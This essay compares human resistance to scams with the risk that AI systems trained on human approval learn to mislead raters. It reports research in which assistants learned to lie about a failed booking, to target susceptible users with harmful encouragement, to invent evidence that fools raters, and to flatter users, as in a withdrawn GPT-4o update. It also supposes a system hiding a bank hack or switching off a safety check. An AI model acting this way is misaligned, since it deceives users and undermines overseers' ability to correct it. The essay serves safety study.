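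The same experiment suggests that pressure may also change the standard. It randomly assigned students to face the request or only imagine it. Without a notice of their rights, 83% of those who faced the request thought a reasonable person would comply, compared with 27% of those who imagined it. With the notice, the figures were 68% and 39%. A few seconds of mild social pressure seem to have changed what many students considered reasonable, perhaps because they wanted to justify what they had just done.

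The result could have more innocent explanations. Students who faced the request had learned how hard it was to refuse, and those who complied had seen the experimenter bring the phone straight back. Some may also have thought the question asked what most people would do, in which case their answers were more accurate than the other students'. The result is modest evidence that the concept of consent fails, though stronger than the evidence from the bystander or the warned victim. Asking the same students again a week later would help, because a real change in their standard should outlast the pressure.

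## How people resist, and whether they have already faced capable opponents

Most students in the phone experiments complied with an odd request from a stranger, but some cognitive scientists argue that people are good at working out whom to believe. They argue that people developed this skill because others have tried to deceive them for as long as humans have talked. If these scientists are right, human judgment has already faced capable opponents.

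### Vigilance as an evolved defence

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) start from a conflict of interest between listeners, who want true and useful information, and speakers, who want to influence them and can sometimes do so better with a falsehood than with the truth. If speakers could mislead people at will, listening would stop being worthwhile and communication would collapse. Sperber and colleagues infer that people can adjust their trust well enough for both speakers and listeners to benefit on average, and that this ability evolved together with communication.

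Listeners check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already know. This is similar to walking down a crowded street, where people pass close to strangers without fear because they all watch where the others are going, usually without noticing it, and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly. These checks appear early. Children notice a misused word at 16 months, and by the age of four they expect a dishonest person to give them false information.

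Hasson and colleagues found that people did not automatically accept statements whose falsehood would matter, such as a claim that somebody is a good father. Earlier experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert had seemed to show that people accept whatever they hear and reject it only afterwards. His participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, but they had no reason to care what a Monishna was.

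The evolutionary argument concerns averages, which limits what it can prove. Suppose a share $d$ of messages are lies and a listener believes a share $a$ of those lies and every honest message. If an honest message is worth $g$ and believing a lie costs $L$, listening pays when

$$(1-d)\,g>d\,a\,L.$$

If 5% of messages are lies and the listener believes half of them, listening is beneficial on average as long as a believed lie does less than 38 times as much harm as an honest message does good. Evolution could therefore produce people who rarely misjudge ordinary messages but would still lose everything to a skilled swindler, provided such swindlers were rare.

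### Stubborn, not gullible

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, extended the theory in his 2020 book, *Not Born Yesterday*. In *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, he argues that people resist new ideas by default and that they make more mistakes by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

Mercier relies on both laboratory experiments and failures of mass persuasion. The University of New England's summary of one of his talks, *Not Born Yesterday*, gives examples of these failures ranging from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. The small average effects of advertising also fit his view. Wei Dai, by contrast, offered Nazism as a possible case of successful exploitation. Settling that disagreement would require knowing how many people the propaganda converted and how many already agreed with it.

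Mercier also argues that trusting people are not especially easy to fool. Harkness (2020), reviewing the book, describes experiments in which the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi found that the most trusting participants were also the best at judging whom to trust. One explanation is that people learn by trusting others and sometimes getting hurt. This learning should work well against ordinary cheats, but less well against a con artist who builds trust by keeping small promises and then breaks the last one.

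Mercier has been conned himself. According to Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, a well-dressed stranger claimed to be a doctor late for an urgent appointment and asked him for 20 euros for a taxi. Mercier gave him the money in exchange for a business card, but nobody answered the number on it. The mistake cost him little, and helping people in that situation may still be a good policy.

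Critics accept much of the evidence but doubt how widely it applies. Mercier points out that shoppers lose little when an advertisement nudges them between near-identical brands of soda. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that such responses don't make people gullible, but objects that manipulators can still exploit them. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer raises a different problem in *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*: people in some closed groups that turn dissenters away seem to abandon their usual vigilance altogether. Victims of a long con are similarly cut off from anyone who might disagree.

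### Vigilant listeners or honest speakers?

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian offers the most detailed criticism of the theory in *The Evolution of Testimony*. He accepts that people look out for deception but argues that they rarely detect it, since they correctly tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time. He thinks communication is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest. Lying takes mental effort, makes most people uncomfortable and can ruin their reputation, so they seldom do it.

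Michaelian adopts Levine's suggestion that people detect lies slightly better than chance only because a few liars give themselves away to almost everyone. Bond and DePaulo's averages allow a rough estimate of how many. People judged 61% of true statements to be honest. If they judged well-told lies the same way, they would catch 39% of them by luck. They actually caught 47% of all lies, which would mean that about 13% of liars gave themselves away. Professional swindlers are unlikely to be among them, so people may have almost no ability to detect a professional from manner alone.

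Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers have a reason to be honest if listeners punish lies or stop believing liars. An observer who sees few lies might then wrongly conclude that listeners' vigilance does little. By the same reasoning, vigilance may help keep capable attackers scarce.

The two explanations make different predictions when liars no longer face the usual consequences. A scammer in another country has little reputation to lose, and software can write a lie as easily as the truth. Michaelian notes that a strong tendency to believe others may have suited small groups, where people could find out about lies later, but may no longer suit one-off dealings with strangers. Reported losses to imposter scams, in which criminals pose as a bank, a government agency or someone else the victim trusts, nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025.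 We would expect such an increase if fear of consequences had been preventing much of the deception, though a rise in the number of attempts could also explain it.

### Have capable opponents always been common?

The strongest objection to the argument is that people have cheated and persuaded one another throughout history, so capable opponents were never rare. Rivals, suitors, traders and politicians have human intelligence and strong motives. Some have known their targets for decades and know far more about them than a phisher can find online. People today descend from those who coped with such opponents, and have also inherited proverbs, laws and habits developed in response to earlier deceptions.

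Defenders of the argument can reply that human opponents were slow, expensive, punishable and limited to what humans can think of. The first two limits are well documented, and they kept any one person from giving individual attention to a million people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, the AI replied far faster and at greater length than the debaters, and in the phishing experiments, software wrote personalized emails for a few cents each.

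Punishment already limits human scammers less than it once did. The threat of it probably deterred cheats much better in a village, where everyone knew them. The FTC has brought a dozen enforcement actions and obtained over $70 million for victims since its rule against impersonation took effect in April 2024. That sum is roughly 1% of what people reported losing to imposter scams in 2024 and 2025, which was about $6.5 billion.

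Evidence for the last limit is weak, because neither of two results suggests that software has found a weakness in people that no human could exploit. In one, two very different algorithms each steered people to the target square about 70% of the time. In the other, the AI persuader lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length. But both results come from short tasks, and Shah's point about explicit reasoning gives only a general reason to expect people to cope with a new kind of attack.

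A better test would compare AI systems with skilled human deceivers on the same targets, allowing each the same time, number of words and attempts. If the AI systems' success rate stopped rising as the models improved, that would suggest that people's long experience with one another had prepared them fairly well, and that the main new danger was the volume of deception. If it kept rising well beyond that of the best humans, human opponents would have been a weak test of people's judgment.

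New kinds of scam could provide further evidence of how people resist. If people are protected mainly by stories about known tricks, a new trick should work best when it first appears and less well as people hear about it. Novelty should matter less if people rely on general checks that work on any trick. To tell which is true, researchers would need success rates per attempt over several years, which can't be worked out from total losses.

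### The reflex to stop

The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe how ordinary people resist deception in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to hand over the cash in the drawer. Almost any worker would refuse. Instinct makes people careful about anything high-stakes or irreversible, social experience teaches them whom to trust, and workplaces give them procedures and a manager to ask.

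People also stop and reconsider when something feels wrong, which Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex. This reflex responds to things that stand out, so a con artist can avoid triggering it by moving slowly. In romance-baiting, scammers talk to the victim for weeks before mentioning an investment, so the suggestion comes from a familiar person.

In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants claiming to be a police officer and, over long calls, persuaded managers to strip-search employees. The managers would surely have refused such a request from most strangers, but the caller claimed an authority above their own and kept them talking.

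Once people become suspicious, a fraud can collapse quickly. Schneier also discusses Madbird, a fake design company that recruited real staff during the pandemic. A designer who wondered about her future commute looked up the office address and found a block of flats. Staff then used simple image searches to discover that the company had stolen most of its work from other websites and that at least six senior colleagues did not exist. The deception was easy to expose, but staff hadn't checked earlier because they had no reason to.

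### Colleagues who raise the alarm

An organisation can benefit when only a few of its members are suspicious, as long as they tell someone. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. 10.4% clicked and 9.6% reported the email. As in earlier studies, training had no clear effect on either rate.

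The researchers also compared the times of the first report and the first click for each combination of email template and training group. The report came first in 36% to 55% of these combinations. When it did, security staff typically had about half an hour before anyone clicked. That is enough time for software to remove the message from other inboxes, but little time for a team to investigate each report by hand.

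These figures don't suggest that suspicious employees are especially quick. Nearly as many people reported as clicked, so the first report would come before the first click about 48% of the time even if both groups acted equally fast. The estimates are also rough, because only 17 templates received both clicks and reports. A report that comes after the first click can still protect everyone who hasn't yet opened the email, but one stolen password may be enough for an attacker.

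Rozema and Davis also ran a large workplace test of the Phish Scale, a method from NIST, the US standards agency, for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect. Raters count visible warning signs, such as spelling errors and suspicious links, and judge how well the email's story fits the recipient's work. An email is rated hard to detect if it has few warning signs and its story fits well.

| Rated difficulty | Emails sent | Click rate |
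|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | 5,721 | 7.0% |
| Medium | 2,279 | 8.7% |
| Hard to detect | 4,511 | 15.0% |

The click rate doubled from the easiest group of emails to the hardest. Still, difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, partly because most people ignored even the hard emails. The difficulty scale may become less useful as LLMs produce messages without spelling errors or other obvious flaws.

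The same change could weaken collective defence. A colleague's report protects others who received the same email, or one similar enough for software to recognise. It does less for someone who receives a message written only for them, and Rozema and Davis say it is unclear whether early reports help against spear phishing.

### Checks that do not rely on suspicion

Institutions can require checks even when no one is suspicious. The financial technology firm's email system verifies where messages come from, opens attachments in an isolated environment and can delete messages after delivery. A company can also require a second person's approval, a waiting period or a call to a known number before anyone changes a supplier's bank details.

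A second approval is much more useful when it is independent. Suppose a fake invoice fools each of two employees 10% of the time. If they examine it independently, it gets past both 1% of the time. If the second employee trusts the first instead of checking, the rate stays at 10%. An attacker who can't fool both may therefore try to get one employee to vouch for the payment to the other.

Call-backs also need a channel that the attacker doesn't control. In a British case that Schneier discusses, a fraudster posing as a bank persuaded a customer to hang up and ring the bank, but kept the landline connection open, so the customer was still speaking to the fraudster. Calling from a different phone would have defeated the trick. Delays give victims time to talk to someone and remove the urgency that discourages them from doing so.

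The effects of these payment checks seem harder to measure than clicks. A bank can count the payments it stopped, but it may not know which were fraudulent, or whether the customer later paid another way. Losses by payment method provide a hint. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, people named credit cards in more fraud reports than any other payment method, but lost the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency. Customers usually have a better chance of reversing card payments, which may limit their losses, but criminals seeking very large sums also have reasons to avoid cards.

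### A second opinion from an LLM

Someone considering an investment can now ask an LLM before paying. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared advice from seven LLMs with advice from 1,201 American adults who were asked to act as knowledgeable advisers. The advice covered twelve investment opportunities, including index funds, risky but legal investments and clear frauds, such as a fund promising 40% a year with no ups and downs.

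| Type of investment | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, low risk | 78.3% | 44.1% |
| Legitimate, higher risk | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Fraudulent | 13–14% | 0% |

The LLMs were reluctant to recommend anything, which explains part of the difference. But on a scale from 0 to 5, their warnings averaged about 4.6 for the frauds and close to zero for the low-risk investments, so they could evidently tell the two apart.

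Powdthavee then had the investors push back, for example by saying that friends had already made money. Between 16% and 26% of the human advisers said they had dropped their warnings, compared with at most 8% of the LLMs in any condition. The human figures are less certain, because an LLM that read the advisers' written answers put the rate at only 4% to 12% when investors had been enthusiastic from the start. Among the LLMs, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.3 points on average, while those from Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger.

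The human advisers were members of the public, so the experiment doesn't show that LLMs would do better than professionals. Real frauds are usually less obvious than those in the experiment, where the pressure came from a hopeful investor, not a criminal trying to fool the adviser. Schneier and Raghavan argue that LLMs are much more gullible than people when somebody hides instructions in the text they read. A scammer who expected victims to consult an LLM could try to write a prospectus that misleads both the victim and the LLM, and Powdthavee did not test this.

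An LLM is independent of the scammer and can warn a victim at any hour without judging them. It helps only if the victim asks it, describes the offer accurately and believes the answer, and a scammer who has spent weeks building trust can try to prevent all three.

### Why the reports do not give a success rate

About one million people reported imposter scams to the FTC in 2025, and roughly four in five of them lost no money, according to Quartz. Among those who lost money, the median loss was $700. The share who lost nothing depends on who chooses to file a report, so it doesn't establish that these scams fail 80% of the time.

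Let $s$ be the true share of attempts that succeed, and let $r_L$ and $r_N$ be the chances that someone reports an attempt after losing money and after losing nothing. If 20% of reports involve a loss, then

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=0.25\cdot\frac{r_N}{r_L}.$$

The same reports are compatible with a true success rate of 0.5%, if people are 50 times as likely to report a scam when they have lost money, or 33%, if shame makes those who lost money half as likely to report it.

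The share of people reporting any kind of fraud to the FTC who had lost money can change sharply in a year. It rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same. In 2025, reports of government impersonation scams rose by 40%, and the FTC (2026) attributes this partly to mass messages about unpaid road tolls. A wave of messages that many people recognise and report could lower the share who lost money without anyone becoming harder to fool.

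Surveys can also mislead by counting fraud against people the respondent knows. *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026) cites a survey in which 62% of people said that they or someone they knew had experienced financial fraud in the past three years. If each answer covers 50 people whose experiences are independent, an individual fraud rate of only about 1.9% would produce that figure. If each covers 10 people, the rate would need to be about 9%.

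Famous scams are an even worse guide to the success rate. Journalists write about swindlers who took millions and seldom about the many who got nothing, which makes people look easier to fool than they are. Famous cases also exclude frauds that nobody discovered, which may include some of the most skilful. Defenders of human judgment are selective too when they cite failed propaganda campaigns, which are weak evidence of what a patient swindler could do to one isolated person.

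### How much protection comes from other people

People resist crude attempts to deceive them mostly on their own. They ignore or recognise many scams without help, and some people are consistently harder to fool than others. Against a skilled attacker, most of the protection seems to come from the people and checks around them. People are poor at detecting lies from how someone behaves, and training barely changes how often they click on phishing links, but a phone call or an outsider's question can expose a deception they would have missed alone.

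These defences also depend on one another. Suppose a fraud convinces someone with probability $q$. Before paying, the victim consults an independent person or institution with probability $a$, and that check stops the payment with probability $c$. The chance of a loss is

$$q\,(1-a\,c).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scam convinces 20% of its targets and that consulting someone prevents the loss 90% of the time. If half of the convinced victims consult someone, a target's chance of losing money is 11%. If the scammer persuades them to keep the plan secret and only one in ten consults anyone, the chance rises to about 18%, even though their own judgment is no worse. A bank that checked every such payment would reduce it to 2% if its check worked as well as consulting someone. The bank's check would probably work less well, since some customers pay despite a warning.

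## What this means for AI systems trained on human judgments

People depend heavily on colleagues, banks and second opinions when they face a skilled swindler. But people who rate AI systems' answers often work alone and quickly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that much of this feedback comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each judgment. Developers train AI systems on such ratings, and one plan for keeping powerful systems safe depends on them.

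The plan is to make AI systems corrigible by having people judge which behaviour is helpful and leaves the user informed and in control, then training the systems to do more of it. Nobody would need to write down everything people value, because users could correct whatever mistakes the system still made. But if people can't reliably tell whether a system leaves its user in control or only seems to, both kinds of system can earn the same approval, and training may reward the mere appearance of user control.

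### How approval becomes behaviour

AI systems are usually trained on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Meta trained its ad-writing model in much the same way, but used clicks instead of ratings.

1. People rate the system's answers, often by choosing the better of two. They bring their biases with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of ratings collected by the AI company Anthropic, in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's own beliefs.
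2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, because asking people every time would cost too much. The reward model learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgment.
3. The system writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Repeating this amounts to a search for whatever earns approval.

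Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. $R^*$ is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. $R^{\text{human}}$ is what a rater with limited time approves. $R^{\text{train}}$ is a reward model's estimate of that approval, and the training algorithm uses only this one. A person reading an answer that exploits a quirk of the reward model will notice, but will be fooled if the answer exploits a weakness that the reward model learned from people.

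A toy case shows how the third step can go wrong. Suppose 70% of a system's answers are good, and raters approve 90% of those, since a good answer is sometimes unwelcome. Another 29% are obviously bad, and raters approve 10% of them. The last 1% are bad but very convincing, and raters approve 99% of them. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, the share of kind $i$ after $k$ rounds is

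$$s_i(k)=\frac{s_i\,a_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j s_j\,a_j^{\,k}},$$

where $s_i$ is its starting share and $a_i$ its approval rate.

| Rounds of training | Good | Obviously bad | Bad but convincing | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 67% |
| 3 | 98% | under 0.1% | 2% | 90% |
| 50 | 37% | 0% | 63% | 96% |

The system gets much better in the first three rounds and much worse over the next 47, but approval rises throughout. A developer who watched only approval would think the system was steadily improving. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one Meta used, would slow the decline.

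The decline happens only because raters approve convincing bad answers more often than good ones. If they approved both 99% of the time, the convincing bad answers would never exceed 1.5%. Such a gap seems possible, since on Fan and colleagues' exam questions people trusted wrong answers in the most convincing style more than right ones.

### Meeting a hard case and searching for one

A judge's weaknesses matter more when something searches for them. If an AI system drafts one proposal for its owner to review, the owner's ordinary error rate is a fair guide to the risk, but that rate understates the risk if the system writes 1,000 drafts and submits the one most likely to win approval. As with a scammer's many message variants, one draft may well fool the owner even if each is unlikely to, and the system may submit that one.

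Search can happen during training, as in the toy case, or while people use the system. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot searched during the conversation by picking each reply from several candidates.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a capable system would also search for flaws in its own learned standard of good behaviour. Some argue that a planner that ranks plans by score will favour plans whose scores are mistakenly high. Others reply that a system can also choose how it plans. A system with a roughly right standard would have little reason to look for cases where that standard fails, they argue, just as people who know they are easily swayed have little reason to ask for the most convincing plan possible. Even if this reply is correct, human raters can still be misled, because training selects for their approval regardless of what the system would prefer.

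### Simulated users and a failed booking

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on users' approval leads it to manipulate them even when nobody asks for it. They took a small model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other LLMs.

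In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from making the trip.

In another setting, users told the model that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging them, it learned to identify those users from cues in their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

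As with advertising, a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. At that rate, standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, found no difference from the original model.

The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour. They mixed in examples of safe conduct, up to 75% of the training data, which had little effect on the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on those standard tests. They also had GPT-4o mini filter out conversations that looked harmful before they trained the model. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

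The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harm, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would do so. It gives stronger evidence that a model can learn to find such people, if they exist, even when its designers intend no harm. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually because, as Williams and colleagues note, a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

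### Real raters and a disputed result

Wen and colleagues tested real people's judgment. They used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
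|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, the share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were barely more accurate. The reading model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong choice. Programs written after training were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the raters' simple tests. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, but still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

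Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (who also co-led the study with simulated users) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. Because the system could seldom work out the right answer and the reward models could not identify it, the system could learn little except how to sound right.

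The researchers corrected the version with the general reward model, using a newer LLM that could read whole passages. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They then kept the newer LLM but restored the missing information problem. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended partly on the older model or how it was prompted.

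According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that shortened texts and limited information are part of realistic human evaluation. The critics did not repeat the tests with human raters, and they corrected only one of the three versions. The programming task had the same problem to a lesser degree, with about a third of its prompts cut short.

Wen and colleagues' raters did approve more wrong answers, but the likely cause is not RLHF in general but RLHF on questions where the system can rarely be right and the reward cannot reflect whether it is. Those conditions are a flaw in a reading test, but they could become normal when people supervise work too difficult for them to check. A more capable system might at least be able to find the right answer, though this would help only if raters could recognise it.

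### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

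Before release, the update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. The company had therefore used approval both to train the model and to check it, so the check was not independent of the training.

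People also caught the mistake. The testers noticed something before release, and within days the company decided the behaviour was unacceptable. But flattery is fairly easy to recognise across many conversations, and a subtler fault might have lasted longer. OpenAI's explanation is also an early assessment of several changes made together, so it can't show how much the new ratings contributed.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also argues that most of the evidence on sycophancy is observational and does not cleanly separate the causes. It proposes a training method that stops a model from agreeing with users more than it did before training, while keeping it as close as possible to the normally trained version. This would stop training from strengthening one known bias, but it would not protect against weaknesses in raters that nobody has identified.

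### Large questions and small ones

Corrigibility is harder to judge than flattery because the rater has to understand what the user wants and whether the user is still in control. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai doubted that people could safely teach it. Dai was responding to a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop RLHF. Under the proposal, a person would break a difficult task into pieces and pass them to copies of a trained AI system. Developers would then train a better system to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process. The person would see only small pieces, to protect them from inputs that might corrupt their judgment.

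Dai argued that this protection keeps people from using too much of what they know. A translator knows more about a language than they can explain, and can use that knowledge only when they see whole sentences in context. Judging whether someone is being helpful may be similar. Seeing a whole conversation may corrupt people's judgment, but if they see only fragments, they can't use much of what they know, and the system they teach will take requests too literally. Asking outside experts doesn't remove the problem, since large inputs could corrupt them too.

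Research on fraud supports both halves of this dilemma. Weeks of friendly conversation can win over people who would reject a sudden request for money. But a safety filter missed nearly all romance-baiting conversations because each message looked harmless on its own. Someone who judged an AI system's behaviour one small piece at a time could miss manipulation for the same reason.

Christiano called Dai's argument "a reasonable but not decisive objection". They disagreed partly because Dai had taken "corrigible" to include skill at understanding the user. Dai gave the example of a system that is asked to make money and hacks a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano considered this incompetence. In his view, the system would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it. He thought developers could prevent such deliberate acts more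 easily than every misunderstanding, and he hoped to start with a system that avoided the deliberate acts and became more competent later.

Another participant suggested that researchers could train overseers in advance to spot ambiguous requests. Dai replied that if people applied fixed rules to tiny inputs, researchers might as well write a program to do it. Christiano answered that even people limited to small inputs can express much more than hand-written code. Neither side had tested how small the inputs could be before people stopped recognising manipulation.

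### A pleasant conversation that could persuade anyone

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). He imagines an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photograph albums while deciding how to divide his estate among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A representative selection would be fairer. But if the billionaire wants to give the money to a good charity and has only a vague idea of what makes one good, almost any way of explaining the subject will shape what he ends up valuing.

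Armstrong argues that forbidding threats, lies and other obvious kinds of manipulation would be pointless if an AI system could convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation, because no list of forbidden acts would be complete. Developers would have to judge the system by what people came to believe or value. That requires knowing what people ought to value, and a developer who knew that could build those values in directly and would gain little from corrigibility.

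Christiano replied that what matters is the system's aim, however pleasant the conversation. A user could ask about it. If the system admitted that it was trying to change the user's beliefs in a way the user had not endorsed, the user could object and it would stop. If it lied, further questions would probably reveal inconsistencies unless it made up an elaborate set of supporting lies. Christiano thought this would clearly distinguish corrigible systems from ones that work to undermine the user's understanding.

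Armstrong answered that a system can mislead people with true statements. For example, the valet could say he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible. Dai added that a completely honest system might have a biased understanding of moral philosophy and argue so clearly that the user accepted a wrong conclusion. Christiano accepted that risk because people also make moral errors when they reason alone. He aimed only for a system that helps people in the way they want. Dai worried that small errors could accumulate, because each conversation may change the values the user judges the next one by.

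The experiments on approval training make Christiano's test look less reliable, because a system can mislead people without a hidden aim to confess. Wen and colleagues used a probe, a tool that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It did little better than chance on programs from the model that had learned to mislead through RLHF, although a similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model's written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such a system might say it was trying to help and leave the user no lies to uncover. However, these models were small, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answers.

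Christiano also questioned the comparison between human and machine flaws that Dai discussed with Shah. He agreed that people judge badly on some inputs and that manipulating values is much easier than reasoning correctly about them, but the details of the problem and the available solutions seemed to him too different for the comparison to add much. Scams partly support this view, since swindlers mostly use familiar human habits, and the defense of calling back on a known number has no obvious counterpart in image classification. Dai thought the comparison suggested a larger problem, with bad judgment almost everywhere outside a small, familiar range of inputs rather than a few rare bugs. Scams are weak evidence about that claim, because most imitate ordinary situations.

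### Safe on the inputs a system meets

Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) argues that an AI system can be safe without flawless motives. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce systems with strange motives that become catastrophic once the systems are powerful. Carlsmith accepts that the motives may be strange but argues that a system need only behave safely on the inputs it meets. Image classifiers fail on adversarial examples yet can still be reliable enough for everyday use, even with unfamiliar pictures.

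A standard can often be rougher when it is used to reject bad options than when it is used to search for the best one. A fairly good idea of a cat is enough to recognise one in an unusual photograph, but creating the most catlike image possible requires a better idea, because the search can exploit any error in it. Carlsmith wants AI systems to reject dishonest or disobedient actions and then choose among the rest on other grounds. A system with a slightly wrong idea of honesty might then still behave well, just as two people who define honesty differently usually agree about what counts as a lie.

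Carlsmith acknowledges that a system with a long-term goal may look for a harmful action that its filters fail to block. The argument also assumes that developers have already taught the system to follow instructions in safe conditions, using accurate evaluations of whether it does. If exploitable raters approve behaviour that only looks obedient, the system may learn the wrong filter from the start.

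Christiano has suggested that developers can retrain a system on the unusual inputs it produces, as long as no single failure is irreversible. Someone would still have to judge those inputs correctly. Carlsmith hopes that other AI systems will help with evaluation, but they would add little protection if they made the same mistakes as the raters.

### How far the evidence from scams carries over

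Deceptive methods can develop in any process that produces variations, measures which ones succeed and keeps those. Approval training is such a process, so it can produce deceptive methods even if nobody involved intends to deceive. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary learned to repay generously at first and then stop, though nobody told it to. Even scammers, who do intend to deceive, can copy wording that works without knowing why it works.

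A scammer has no honest way to get a stranger's savings, while an AI system can often earn approval by being correct or useful. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, training improved accuracy once the system could find the right answers and the reward model could check them. Scam success rates may therefore overstate how often training on human approval will produce deception on tasks that raters can check.

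Other differences make raters more exposed than scam victims. A scammer usually gets only a few attempts before the target grows suspicious, but a system in training can make vastly more against a reward model that doesn't adjust to them. What works on the model can also work on people, as it did for Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. A request for money may also prompt a victim to check, whereas an AI system's answer needs only a favourable rating, and the rater loses nothing by giving one. A mistake that many raters share can affect everyone who later uses the system.

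Developers have some defences that scam victims lack. They can stop training, inspect records of what the system did and give raters more time. They can also keep a separate group of judges whose ratings never enter training, so the system does not learn what those particular judges approve of. These judges would still have common human weaknesses, and a developer would have to take their doubts seriously even when users were pleased.

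Better records help only when the rater is missing a fact. In the booking experiment, a record of the failed booking would have exposed the lie. Records would not help with users who wanted encouragement to do something harmful, because those users knew what the assistant had said and approved of it. Raters judging corrigibility could fail in either way. They might not know that a system had switched off a safety check, or they might know and accept its explanation that the check was only getting in the user's way.
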